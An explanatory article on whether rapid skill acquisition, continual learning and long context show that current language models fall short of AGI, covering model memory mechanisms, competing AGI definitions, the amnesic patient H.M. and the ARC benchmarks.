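# Rapid skill acquisition, continual learning and very long context as reasons to deny that current language models are AGI

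## How do large language models take in new information?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability. Researchers disagree on whether today's large language models, the technology behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, already qualify, and part of the disagreement is about learning. A new employee picks up a firm's habits from a handful of corrections and still has them a year later. Sceptics argue that language models cannot match this because they need too much experience to master an unfamiliar task, keep too little of what they learn, or reason poorly when the input is very long. Continual learning means lasting improvement from a sequence of experiences without the loss of earlier abilities. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a newsletter article from early 2026, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack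 of it a "huge huge problem". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested that the problem is easier than it seems.

Judging such claims takes some knowledge of what happens inside these systems when somebody gives them a new piece of information.

### Tokens, weights and training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and spaces. AI Toolbox, a software guide that draws on Anthropic's documentation, gives a rate of about 0.555 words per token for recent Claude models, so a million tokens is about 555,000 words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

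The model's weights determine those probabilities. They are numbers, such as −0.180 or 0.191 in an example from Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, and each one sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another. Large models have many billions of them. They are set through training rather than by hand, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is wrong. Post-training then refines the model. Developers may train it further on examples of a particular kind of work, a form of fine-tuning, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

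Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. The newsletter Transformer points out that praising an answer in a chat does not change them. There are good reasons to keep the weights fixed. New training can damage old abilities, and hostile users could steer a model that updated itself on their feedback. The computer scientist Yejin Choi added at Davos that safety tests on a model may no longer hold if it keeps changing after the tests. Developers do continue to fine-tune released models, but in separate rounds that each produce a new fixed set of weights.

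Some recent experiments break this rule. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a preprint of 16 November 2026. In it, researchers from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities let an open model with 27 billion weights edit some of them directly, without training tools. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

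### Attention and the key-value cache

The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so they can't carry new information through it. In the transformer, the network design that most leading models use, attention carries that information.

For every token, each layer of the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The key is like the label on a record in a filing system, the value its contents, and the query a search request. To process the newest token, the model compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the match scores into shares that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions. The output is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where q is the query, K and V hold the stored keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into shares. When the model processes a pronoun late in a document, it can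 therefore give a large share to the name the pronoun refers to, even if that name appeared thousands of tokens earlier.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software saves them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at each step. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) divides the process into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. During decoding, it processes one new token at a time, adds that token's key and value to the cache, and attends to everything already stored there.

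This storage takes a lot of memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates its size for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. For each token, every layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token therefore needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, where the first 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. A million tokens would take 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the model's weights occupy. Other designs need less per token (DeepSeek-V2 needs about 69,000 bytes), but the total still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

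A single sentence in a prompt leaves records that the model can use when it processes every later token, so its behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated in 2020.

### Three places for new information

Surveys of the field classify the options similarly. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), for example, distinguishes memory in the weights, working memory in the context window, and explicit memory in external storage.

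The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. According to *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, everything counts toward this limit: standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents, images, the results of tool use, and the answer the model is generating. In late November 2026 the page listed a window of one million tokens for Anthropic's newer models and 200,000 for the others. If the input alone exceeds the limit, the service rejects the request.

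The harness is the software around the model that controls what goes into the context window, which tools the model can use and what the system keeps. This matters for claims about what "the AI" remembers, because ChatGPT is a model plus a harness, and the harness can change overnight while the model stays the same. Harnesses commonly use compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version that can keep the latest exchanges word for word and summarise only the older ones. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software also offers cruder methods, such as trimming the history and deleting old tool results (UK AISI, *Compaction*). All of these methods lose information, and *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) notes that details left out of a summary can't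 later be recovered from it.

An outside store is a file, database or collection of documents separate from the model. The "memory" feature of a chat product is usually an outside store. Its contents have no effect until the harness places them in the context window, either by loading a note at the start of a session or by retrieval (searching the store for relevant passages). Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Remember* that a search tool alone does not amount to memory. A person or program must also decide what to save, when to revise it, and which note to use when two conflict.

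The only other place to store new information is the model's weights, which developers usually change by fine-tuning. They can adjust all the weights, or leave them unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats adapters as a compromise because they store information in trained parameters without altering the original model.

| | Context window | Outside store | Weights |
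|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of writing | Immediate, as the model processes the text | Quick: one entry in a file or database | Slow: preparing examples, training, testing |
| Capacity | Up to a million tokens in many current models | As large as the disk, though only retrieved passages count at any moment | Large, but new material shares the space with everything learned before |
| Persistence | Until the session ends or compaction drops it | Until somebody deletes it | Across all sessions, unless later training overwrites it |
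| Cost | Little to write, but every further request has to carry the text | Cheap storage, plus the search and the tokens it adds | High at the start, then little or nothing per request |
| Correction | Add or edit a sentence | Revise or delete the entry | Hard to confine to one fact; may need retraining |

Two of these entries need qualification. Providers can save the key-value cache of a prompt that many requests share, which lowers the price of sending it again, but Anthropic notes that the saved text still takes up room in the context window. Chlon and Huang (2026) point out in *When Thoughts Become Memory* that deleting a passage from the context means recomputing the cache entries for all the text after it, because those entries depend on the passage.

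### One instruction in four situations

Suppose that an employee tells a model that the company's invoices use day-first dates, and then uploads an invoice dated 03/04/2026.

In the same session, the model should report 3 April, because the instruction is in the context and attention can draw on it when the ambiguous date comes up. The instruction needed only one sentence and took effect at once. The main danger is that compaction in a long session produces a summary that omits the rule.

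The next morning the employee opens a new session, and because the harness has no memory feature, the model no longer has the sentence. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this condition to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. The model falls back on whatever its training made likely, and may well report 4 March. It can still get some invoices right, because 23/04/2026 has only one possible reading and a London address suggests that the day comes first. A fair test of memory would have to use dates that are ambiguous without the rule.

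Now suppose the harness saved a note, "this company's invoices use day-first dates", and loads it into the new session. The model has the same information about the date format as on the first day, so it answers 3 April again. Nothing in the model has changed between the two mornings, so the result depends on the note. The harness might never write the note, or might store it where a search for "payment deadline" does not find it. The note will also be out of date if the company switches formats, although anyone can open the file and correct it.

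Fine-tuning takes more work, since training on the bare sentence might not be enough. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) cites earlier work in which models trained on statements like "B's mother is A" could not answer "Who is A's son?", and notes that good generalisation from fine-tuning often takes hundreds to thousands of examples. The company would do better to assemble a few hundred invoices with the correct readings. If the training works, the new version reports 3 April in every session with no reminder in the context. But it may also read dates as day-first for an American supplier whose invoices put the month first, and nobody could correct that by editing a line in a file.

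Whether fine-tuning or in-context learning works better depends on the task. The 2025 study compared them by training models on a set of facts or placing the same facts in the context, and found that in-context learning generalised better across its datasets. Adding training examples that restated the facts in other ways narrowed the difference. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both methods on artificial languages and found that fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same language as the examples, while the two did about equally well on closely related languages. The models in that study included older and fairly small ones such as Llama-2-7B, so its ranking may not hold for current systems. Fine-tuning seems to suit large numbers of similar cases, while context seems to suit facts that must be combined with others in ways the training examples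 didn't cover.

Chlon and Huang measure the gain from new information by either route in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model gives the correct answer with the information and the probability it gives without it. If the model gives 3 April a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.98 after the instruction, the gain is log₂(0.98/0.5), or about 0.97 bits. The same calculation works for a fine-tuned model with an empty context. They prove that, on average, the gain equals the information stored about the question, plus a "prior repair", minus a "decoding loss". Prior repair is a correction of the model's general expectations, which even an uninformative context can bring about. Sample questions with random answers can still help, for example, because they show the expected format. Decoding loss is how far the prediction falls short of the best one the stored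 information would allow. These terms distinguish a forgotten rule from a misapplied one, though both may produce the same wrong date. The paper is a preprint, and its language experiments rely largely on GPT-2, a model from 2019, so it is more useful for its definitions than as evidence about today's systems.

### Speed, retention and span

Arguments about AGI often conflate three properties that are separate in the invoice example. One is how fast a system learns, meaning how much experience it needs before its behaviour improves. The first conversation was a success by this measure, because one sentence achieved what took several hundred examples with fine-tuning.

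How a model takes in information is a separate question from how long it retains it. The lesson from that one sentence was gone the next day, while the one learned laboriously remained. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Memory for Large Language Models*. Two axes of their scheme for classifying memory inside models are when a memory can change and how long its contents continue to have an effect. They class the key-value cache as a memory that changes during use but lasts only a short time.

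Span is the amount of material a system can reason over at once. Reading a date takes one rule and one invoice, but finding which of 4,000 invoices a supplier has billed twice, under two date formats and slightly different descriptions, requires comparing many records at once. A system could learn quickly, never forget a rule, and still fail at this. A longer context window gives more room for such work but does not help with retention. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) observes that a larger context provides no storage that lasts from one session to the next. A model that finds the duplicate in a million tokens of invoices will therefore need all of them again in the next session.

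## Why do some definitions of AGI require fast and lasting learning?

The argument that current language models are not AGI rests on two premises, that AGI requires a certain ability to learn and that current models lack it. Tests can show whether the models lack this ability, but whether AGI requires it depends on what the term means, and researchers have never agreed on that.

The phrase "a certain ability to learn" can refer to different abilities. The model in the invoice example learned its rule quickly but did not retain it. If a critic uses a definition of AGI that requires fast learning, evidence that models forget does not show that they fail to meet it. It therefore matters whether each definition requires speed, retention or span, and whether failing completely at one of them rules a system out or only lowers its score.

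### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made learning the core of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that because nobody is born knowing chess, a person who plays it well must have learned it using some general ability that could also have been used to learn many other things. A chess program's skill isn't evidence of such an ability, because its makers may have written the skill in by hand or supplied so much training that the program hardly needed to generalise. Chollet writes that unlimited prior knowledge or training data lets experimenters "buy" as much skill as they like.

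He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task itself consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range. He gives the same answer to people who complain that critics of AI change their criteria whenever a machine succeeds. He argues that the people who built the chess program showed intelligence in building it, and that those who make this complaint confuse the builders' intelligence with the program they built.

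Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. For a single task, the core of his formula is a ratio:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system already knows about the task at the start. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond what the system practised on. The full formula weights the ratio by the level of skill and the value of the task, then averages over possible courses of training and over all the tasks in scope. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge of a new card game and reach the same standard, one after 10 games and the other after 1,000. The faster learner is more intelligent on this measure, even though both now play equally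 well.

In this scheme, pretraining could count either as experience or as the prior knowledge a model brings to a new task. The choice makes little difference, because the formula adds the two together. Either way, a model that has already seen thousands of similar puzzles gets less credit for solving the next one.

The ratio does not measure what happens after the system reaches the required skill. Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), presents a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse such a rule on closely related puzzles, states that skill acquisition in Chollet's sense means inference within a task and not continual learning. A system could forget each puzzle immediately after solving it and still do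 well. The definition does not involve long inputs either.

Chollet treats intelligence as a matter of degree, so a slow learner rates low rather than unintelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the ARC tests, turned this idea into a criterion by defining AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data, with human performance as the comparison. By this definition, a system that needs far more experience than a person to learn something new is not AGI, however many skills it already has. The criterion is testable but has no natural cut-off, since "efficiently" could mean as fast as the average person, as fast as the best, or within a factor of two. Models now score close to the maximum on the first version of ARC, and the foundation has responded with harder versions.

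### Ten abilities and one zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a much broader definition, under which an AI is AGI if it equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper's many co-authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. To make the definition measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory and gives each one 10% of the total score, with 100% signifying AGI.

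| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

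Long-term memory storage is the ability to acquire information from recent experience and keep it. The framework divides it into linking unrelated items (4%), remembering the gist of stories and events (3%) and word-for-word recall (3%). Its sample questions resemble requests to a colleague for the name of somebody met yesterday, the ending of a draft novel discussed the day before, or a balance sheet in the format agreed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts.

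Fast learning appears under a different heading, on-the-spot reasoning. One percentage point goes to "adaptation", which the framework illustrates with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In that test a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 scored zero. Another four points go to induction, which means discovering an underlying rule, and GPT-5 got two. So the definition gives fast learning, which Chollet considers the essence of intelligence, half the weight of retention. Long inputs have no heading of their own. The framework counts comprehension of long documents under reading, where GPT-5 earned full marks, and comprehension of long videos under working memory.

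A system must score 100% to earn the label, so losing any point rules it out, whether it is the one point in the speed category for moving a mouse pointer quickly or the ten for memory storage. The discussion around the scores gives memory its special status. Hendrycks and colleagues call its absence perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and they warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia" that the high total hides. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the sum.

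*Continual Learning*, a blog post on the paper, calls continual learning "the missing piece of AGI", but by the paper's scores it was only one of several pieces GPT-5 lacked. GPT-5 lost 43 points, 10 of them for memory storage. With perfect memory storage it would have scored 67%, and it would still have had large gaps in vision, speed, working memory and avoiding false statements.

The scores also depend on choices that other evaluators could make differently. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks for people to grade by hand, accept that graders may disagree, and describe equal weighting as one reasonable option among several. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, points out that psychological theory fixes the list of abilities but leaves the weights, the rule for adding them up and the "memory conditions" to the evaluator. The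 memory conditions could change the zero, since a chat product that saves notes may be able to repeat last week's grocery list only if the tester leaves the notes on. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and searchable stores as "capability contortions" that disguise the missing ability, which is one side of a dispute about what counts as part of a system. Their scores also date from October 2025 and describe models that OpenAI has since replaced.

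### Levels of performance and economic value

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scheme called Levels of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes its two measures, performance and generality. Performance is the depth of a system's capabilities compared with human ability at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the six levels of performance, numbered 0 to 5, as no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent system matches at least the median skilled adult, an expert one at least the 90th percentile, and a virtuoso one at least the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everybody.

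According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI systems, Morris and colleagues expect a general system to perform metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills. This requirement doesn't specify how many examples the system may use or how long the skill must last. They also judge systems by their capabilities rather than the processes behind them, so a system that learns a skill from its context could presumably count as much as one that changes its weights.

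Under this scheme, a system that is weak at learning can still count as AGI, but at a lower level. The original table already rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", which many people who deny that current models are AGI would not dispute. The more important question is whether a system has reached the competent level across a wide range of tasks, including learning. *Defining AI Agents* reports a criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general. They propose five levels of generality instead. Google DeepMind has since moved closer to the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which classifies the aspects of human cognition that an AGI system should be able to match.

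OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without mentioning learning. Whether such work requires fast or lasting learning depends on the job. A translator of standard contracts might need little of either, while an office manager has to remember arrangements from one day to the next. Under this definition, the claim that AGI requires lasting learning is a prediction about the labour market, and it would be false if a system did most paid work without that ability. Because the definition only covers "most" work, a system could be useless in every job that depends on accumulated experience and still qualify if those jobs were a minority.

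Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions of AGI. They observe that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, and they decline to follow a reported understanding between OpenAI and Microsoft that AGI would be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. But definitions based on ability can tolerate failures too. In 2022 Marcus proposed to recognise AGI in a single system that succeeded at three out of five varied tasks, which allows two complete failures. He also co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, which allows none.

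| Definition | Fast learning | Lasting learning | Long inputs | Effect of a zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Required; it is the core of the definition | Not required | Not required | A zero for speed blocks the label; the other two do not matter |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Up to 5 points | 10 points | Counted within reading and working memory | Lowers the score and rules out 100% |
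| Morris and colleagues | Learning new skills, with no stated rate | No stated period | No separate requirement | Can hold a system at a lower level |
| OpenAI's charter | Only where the work needs it | Only where the work needs it | Only where the work needs it | Blocks the label only if most valuable work depends on the ability |

None of the four definitions separately requires reasoning over very long inputs. A critic who says current models aren't AGI because they lack this ability has to argue that something the definitions do require, such as reading like an educated adult or doing most paid work, depends on it.

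### Who denies AGI on these grounds

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is the most prominent industry figure to cite learning as a reason why AGI has not arrived. When he was asked at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 whether current systems could match human intelligence, he replied, "I don't think we are there yet." Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* lists the three shortcomings he named: continual learning, long-term planning and consistency across tasks. He put continual learning first, and complained that systems stay frozen after their pre-release training. In Kantrowitz's interview *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, he said that continual learning "has not been cracked yet".

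Hassabis thinks AGI requires more than continual learning. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post that collects his remarks, includes world models (an understanding of how the physical world behaves) and reasoning among the missing capabilities. A system that learned continually but planned badly would presumably still not satisfy him. The post also notes that he sometimes uses "long-term memory" and "continual learning" interchangeably. He does not think the field has taken a wrong turn. The newsletter The AI Corner quotes him as saying in 2026 that "one or 2 things" might be missing on top of methods already known to work.

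Other critics judge whether a system is AGI by how well it learns. Chollet wrote in February 2024 that language models are not AGI but a big curve fitted to a very large dataset, useful for known tasks and unsuited to novelty. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that general intelligence is more than "a large set of skills learned inefficiently", and gives AGI less than a one in a thousand chance of arriving before the end of 2032. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page from Wellesley College's computer science department, argues that a system that is bad at learning probably lacks anything worth calling general intelligence. On this view, the capacity to learn is an important part of intelligence, and without it a system's intelligence would be narrow by definition.

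This requirement is appealing even without Chollet's formula, because new tasks keep appearing and no fixed set of skills, however large, covers next year's software or a company's next reorganisation. But to deal with new tasks, a general system only has to be able to learn what it needs when it needs it, and language models can already do some of that through in-context learning. The enormous amount of text used in pretraining shows that they acquired their initial abilities inefficiently, but it doesn't show whether they are slow to master something new afterwards.

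### The case that AGI has already arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion, that current language models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks wrote it with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, their colleagues at the University of California San Diego. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous).

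They mainly argue against requirements that no human meets. General intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. Children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, in different degrees and with different profiles. It also doesn't require a humanlike design or superhuman results. We judge other people's intelligence by what they do and say, without looking inside their heads, and the four authors think we should judge machines the same way.

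Chen and colleagues then apply three tiers of evidence, which Johnson describes in an article for the university. The lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, another group at San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier covers gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest covers revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judge that leading models have reached the lower two tiers, and that we ask no more than this of a person.

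Critics observe that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that learning less efficiently need not mean being less intelligent, and that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took one year. Johnson adds that they count "instant learning" among the demands that come from industry's interest in profit and exceed what we require of individual people.

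The chess comparison shows only that a quick learner and a slow learner can become equally good at chess, which nobody denies. General intelligence concerns many tasks, including new ones, and there the two masters differ a great deal. In forty years the quick one could master dozens of demanding skills and the slow one perhaps four. Chollet would say that the example measures the wrong thing. The comparison also doesn't address retention, since both masters remember how to play chess.

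Elisa Freschi, a philosopher who commented on the Daily Nous article, thought the answer overlooked how large the difference is. An infant learns a language from very little speech, while a model needs billions of words, so she suspects that the child recognises patterns and the model relies on volume. Another commenter, David Duffy, accepted the difference in data but asked whether it made the two processes incommensurable. Even if the processes differ, that would not refute Chen and colleagues, who do not require intelligence to follow the human design. Freschi's objection has force only for someone who already thinks it matters how a system acquires its abilities.

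The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a reason to hold that view in the same discussion. In principle, a look-up table could store a good answer to every possible typed question. Its behaviour would be perfect, but nobody would call it intelligent, although they might call its makers intelligent. This is close to Chollet's point about chess programs. Language models can give sensible answers to questions that nobody has asked before, so they are not look-up tables. But the example shows that behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system is intelligent, and it makes sense to ask how much of a model's performance comes from its training and how much from working out something new.

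Chen and colleagues' own definition creates a more damaging problem. Daniel Story, another commenter, found it odd that they define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do but dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. Learning raises the same difficulty. Getting better at a job over six months is a cognitive task that most adults can do and a model with fixed weights and no notes cannot. Chen and colleagues can reply that the words "almost all" in their definition permit some gaps, but they would then have to explain why this gap is among the few exceptions when so many other human tasks depend on it.

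The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) adds that they switch from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as though the two were the same. A model might have general intelligence in the broad sense that applies to every normal adult and still fail any of the technical definitions of AGI described above.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the claim when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report by The New Stack that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Gizmodo reports his prediction that people looking back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to about this time. News reports differ on whether he said that Astra itself is AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra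 debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he told journalists it does.

In these accounts, Brockman describes how the moment may look in hindsight. He does not show that Astra meets the charter's definition by outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and he does not say whether AGI requires lasting learning. His remarks are evidence of what a senior figure at OpenAI believes and of how loosely the industry uses the term. They are not a rebuttal to Hassabis, who applies a stricter standard.

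### Patient H.M. and the need for lasting memory

We can test the claim about lasting learning without settling on a definition by looking for a person who lacks the ability. Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., came close. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts and events. Yet he could hold a conversation and solve crosswords, and about two years after the operation he scored 112 on a standard intelligence test, where the average is 100.

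Boaz Barak's *Memento and Large Language Models* (2023) compares ChatGPT with such patients, particularly the hero of the film *Memento*, who remembers his life up to an injury and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos for everything since. In his comment on Daily Nous, Duffy likened language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, another memory disorder, and did not think that such a deficit would stop anybody from being generally intelligent. If that is right, general intelligence does not require much capacity for lasting learning, since H.M. had general intelligence in 1955 and hardly any such capacity.

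One reply is that H.M. had 27 years of ordinary continual learning before his operation, and that the vocabulary, knowledge and habits of reasoning he kept came from those years. On this view, the case shows only that a mind built by continual learning can run for a time without it. A pretrained model also gained its abilities through a long period of learning before its weights stopped changing, but it learned differently. Until the operation, H.M. took in experiences one after another and kept his old abilities as he added new ones. He lost that capacity, whereas the model never had it. Pretraining usually mixes its material together, so the network does not face the same problem of learning in sequence. H.M. also needed far less language than a model does.

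It is harder to see why someone's past should decide whether they are intelligent now. An exact copy of H.M., assembled on the morning of his 1955 test, would have no history of learning, but it would solve the same crosswords and get the same score of 112. It would be strange to call H.M. intelligent but not the copy. H.M.'s earlier life explains where his abilities came from, but a critic needs a further argument to show that intelligence requires such a history.

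The other reply is that H.M. did not lose all lasting learning. Over three days he got better at tracing the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, though each day he had no memory of having tried it before. *Evidence for semantic learning in profound amnesia* (O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin, 2004) reported that he had even acquired some general knowledge after his operation. A language model with fixed weights and no saved notes shows nothing comparable from one session to the next. Its deficit is therefore more complete than H.M.'s, and his case cannot prove that intelligence is compatible with no lasting learning at all. Still, probably no one would have changed their mind about his intelligence if he had failed to improve at the mirror task.

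For work that fits into one session, "amnesia" overstates the model's handicap. H.M. lost track of new information soon after his attention moved elsewhere, while a model with a window of a million tokens can draw on several hundred thousand words until the session ends. It can often read a long contract in the morning and answer detailed questions about it in the afternoon, which someone with H.M.'s condition could not have done.

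H.M.'s case has no bearing on Chollet's definition, which requires fast learning but not retention. It also does little to weaken the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which 100% represents an adult who has mastered every tested dimension. Many intelligent people would score lower. A scholar deaf from birth would lose most or all of the ten points for auditory processing, and a patient with no long-term storage would lose the ten for long-term storage, but nobody would conclude that either lacks intelligence. The definition is meant to capture the full range of abilities of a healthy, educated adult. H.M. did not have that range after 1953, and he depended on other people's care for the rest of his life. His case is therefore evidence against the view that a system without lasting learning cannot be generally intelligent at all, which the Wellesley page comes close to saying. Critics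 can still consistently reserve the term AGI for a system that could take over from a human colleague and still know next month what it learned today.

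## How quickly can current models master an unfamiliar task?

Critics who call language models slow learners usually cite the enormous amount of text used in pretraining, but that amount doesn't show how much experience a finished model needs to master something new, such as an unfamiliar game.

### Learning in training and learning in a session

Sample efficiency during training is how much a model improves per training example. Efficiency within a session is how much its behaviour improves per sentence, example or trial in the context window. These depend on different mechanisms, so a model can have poor sample efficiency during training and still learn efficiently within a session.

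Training is slow because it starts from a network that can do nothing, and because each example can change the weights only slightly. A large change to fit one example could damage what the network learned from the others. So a fact may have to appear many times, in different wordings, before the model can use it flexibly.

But the training text also contains many passages in which something early on determines what comes later. A contract defines a term and then uses it for forty pages, and a rulebook sets out a game before it discusses a sample match. The network can predict the later text well only if it uses the earlier text, so training gradually builds general procedures for picking up a rule from the context and applying it. Building these procedures takes a vast number of examples, but it only has to be done once. Afterwards one sentence about invoice dates is enough, because the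 model can already follow rules and lacks only this one.

A model can also succeed quickly in a session because it practised on thousands of similar tasks in training. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this can happen even when the test stays secret. A developer asks a model to invent and solve more tasks of the same kind, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the successful reasoning, and repeats. Millions of such tasks can cover a field so densely that a new task requires hardly any adaptation. Chollet's formula assigns a lower score to success that rests on such practice. A test that measures only what happens in the session cannot correct for this practice, so its tasks must differ from anything in the training data.

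### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to supply such tasks. Each of its coloured-grid puzzles has its own rule. In the first public contest, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models brought little improvement for years. In 2024, contestants reached 53.5% with test-time training, which updates some of a model's weights while it works on each puzzle. At about the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3 models made progress by reasoning at length before answering.

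ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that combine several steps. Volunteers took a median of 2.2 minutes to solve a puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The winning team in that year's contest scored 24%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on this version and 97.5% on the first.

ARC Prize suspects that practice explains part of the improvement. Its test prompt for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour code. The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training, though this doesn't show how much that raised its score.

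ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small computer games. Twenty-five are public, and the foundation keeps the rest private, with 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its contest. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicks on individual cells. The player isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning. The games avoid letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, collide and fall. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player should have learned earlier. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

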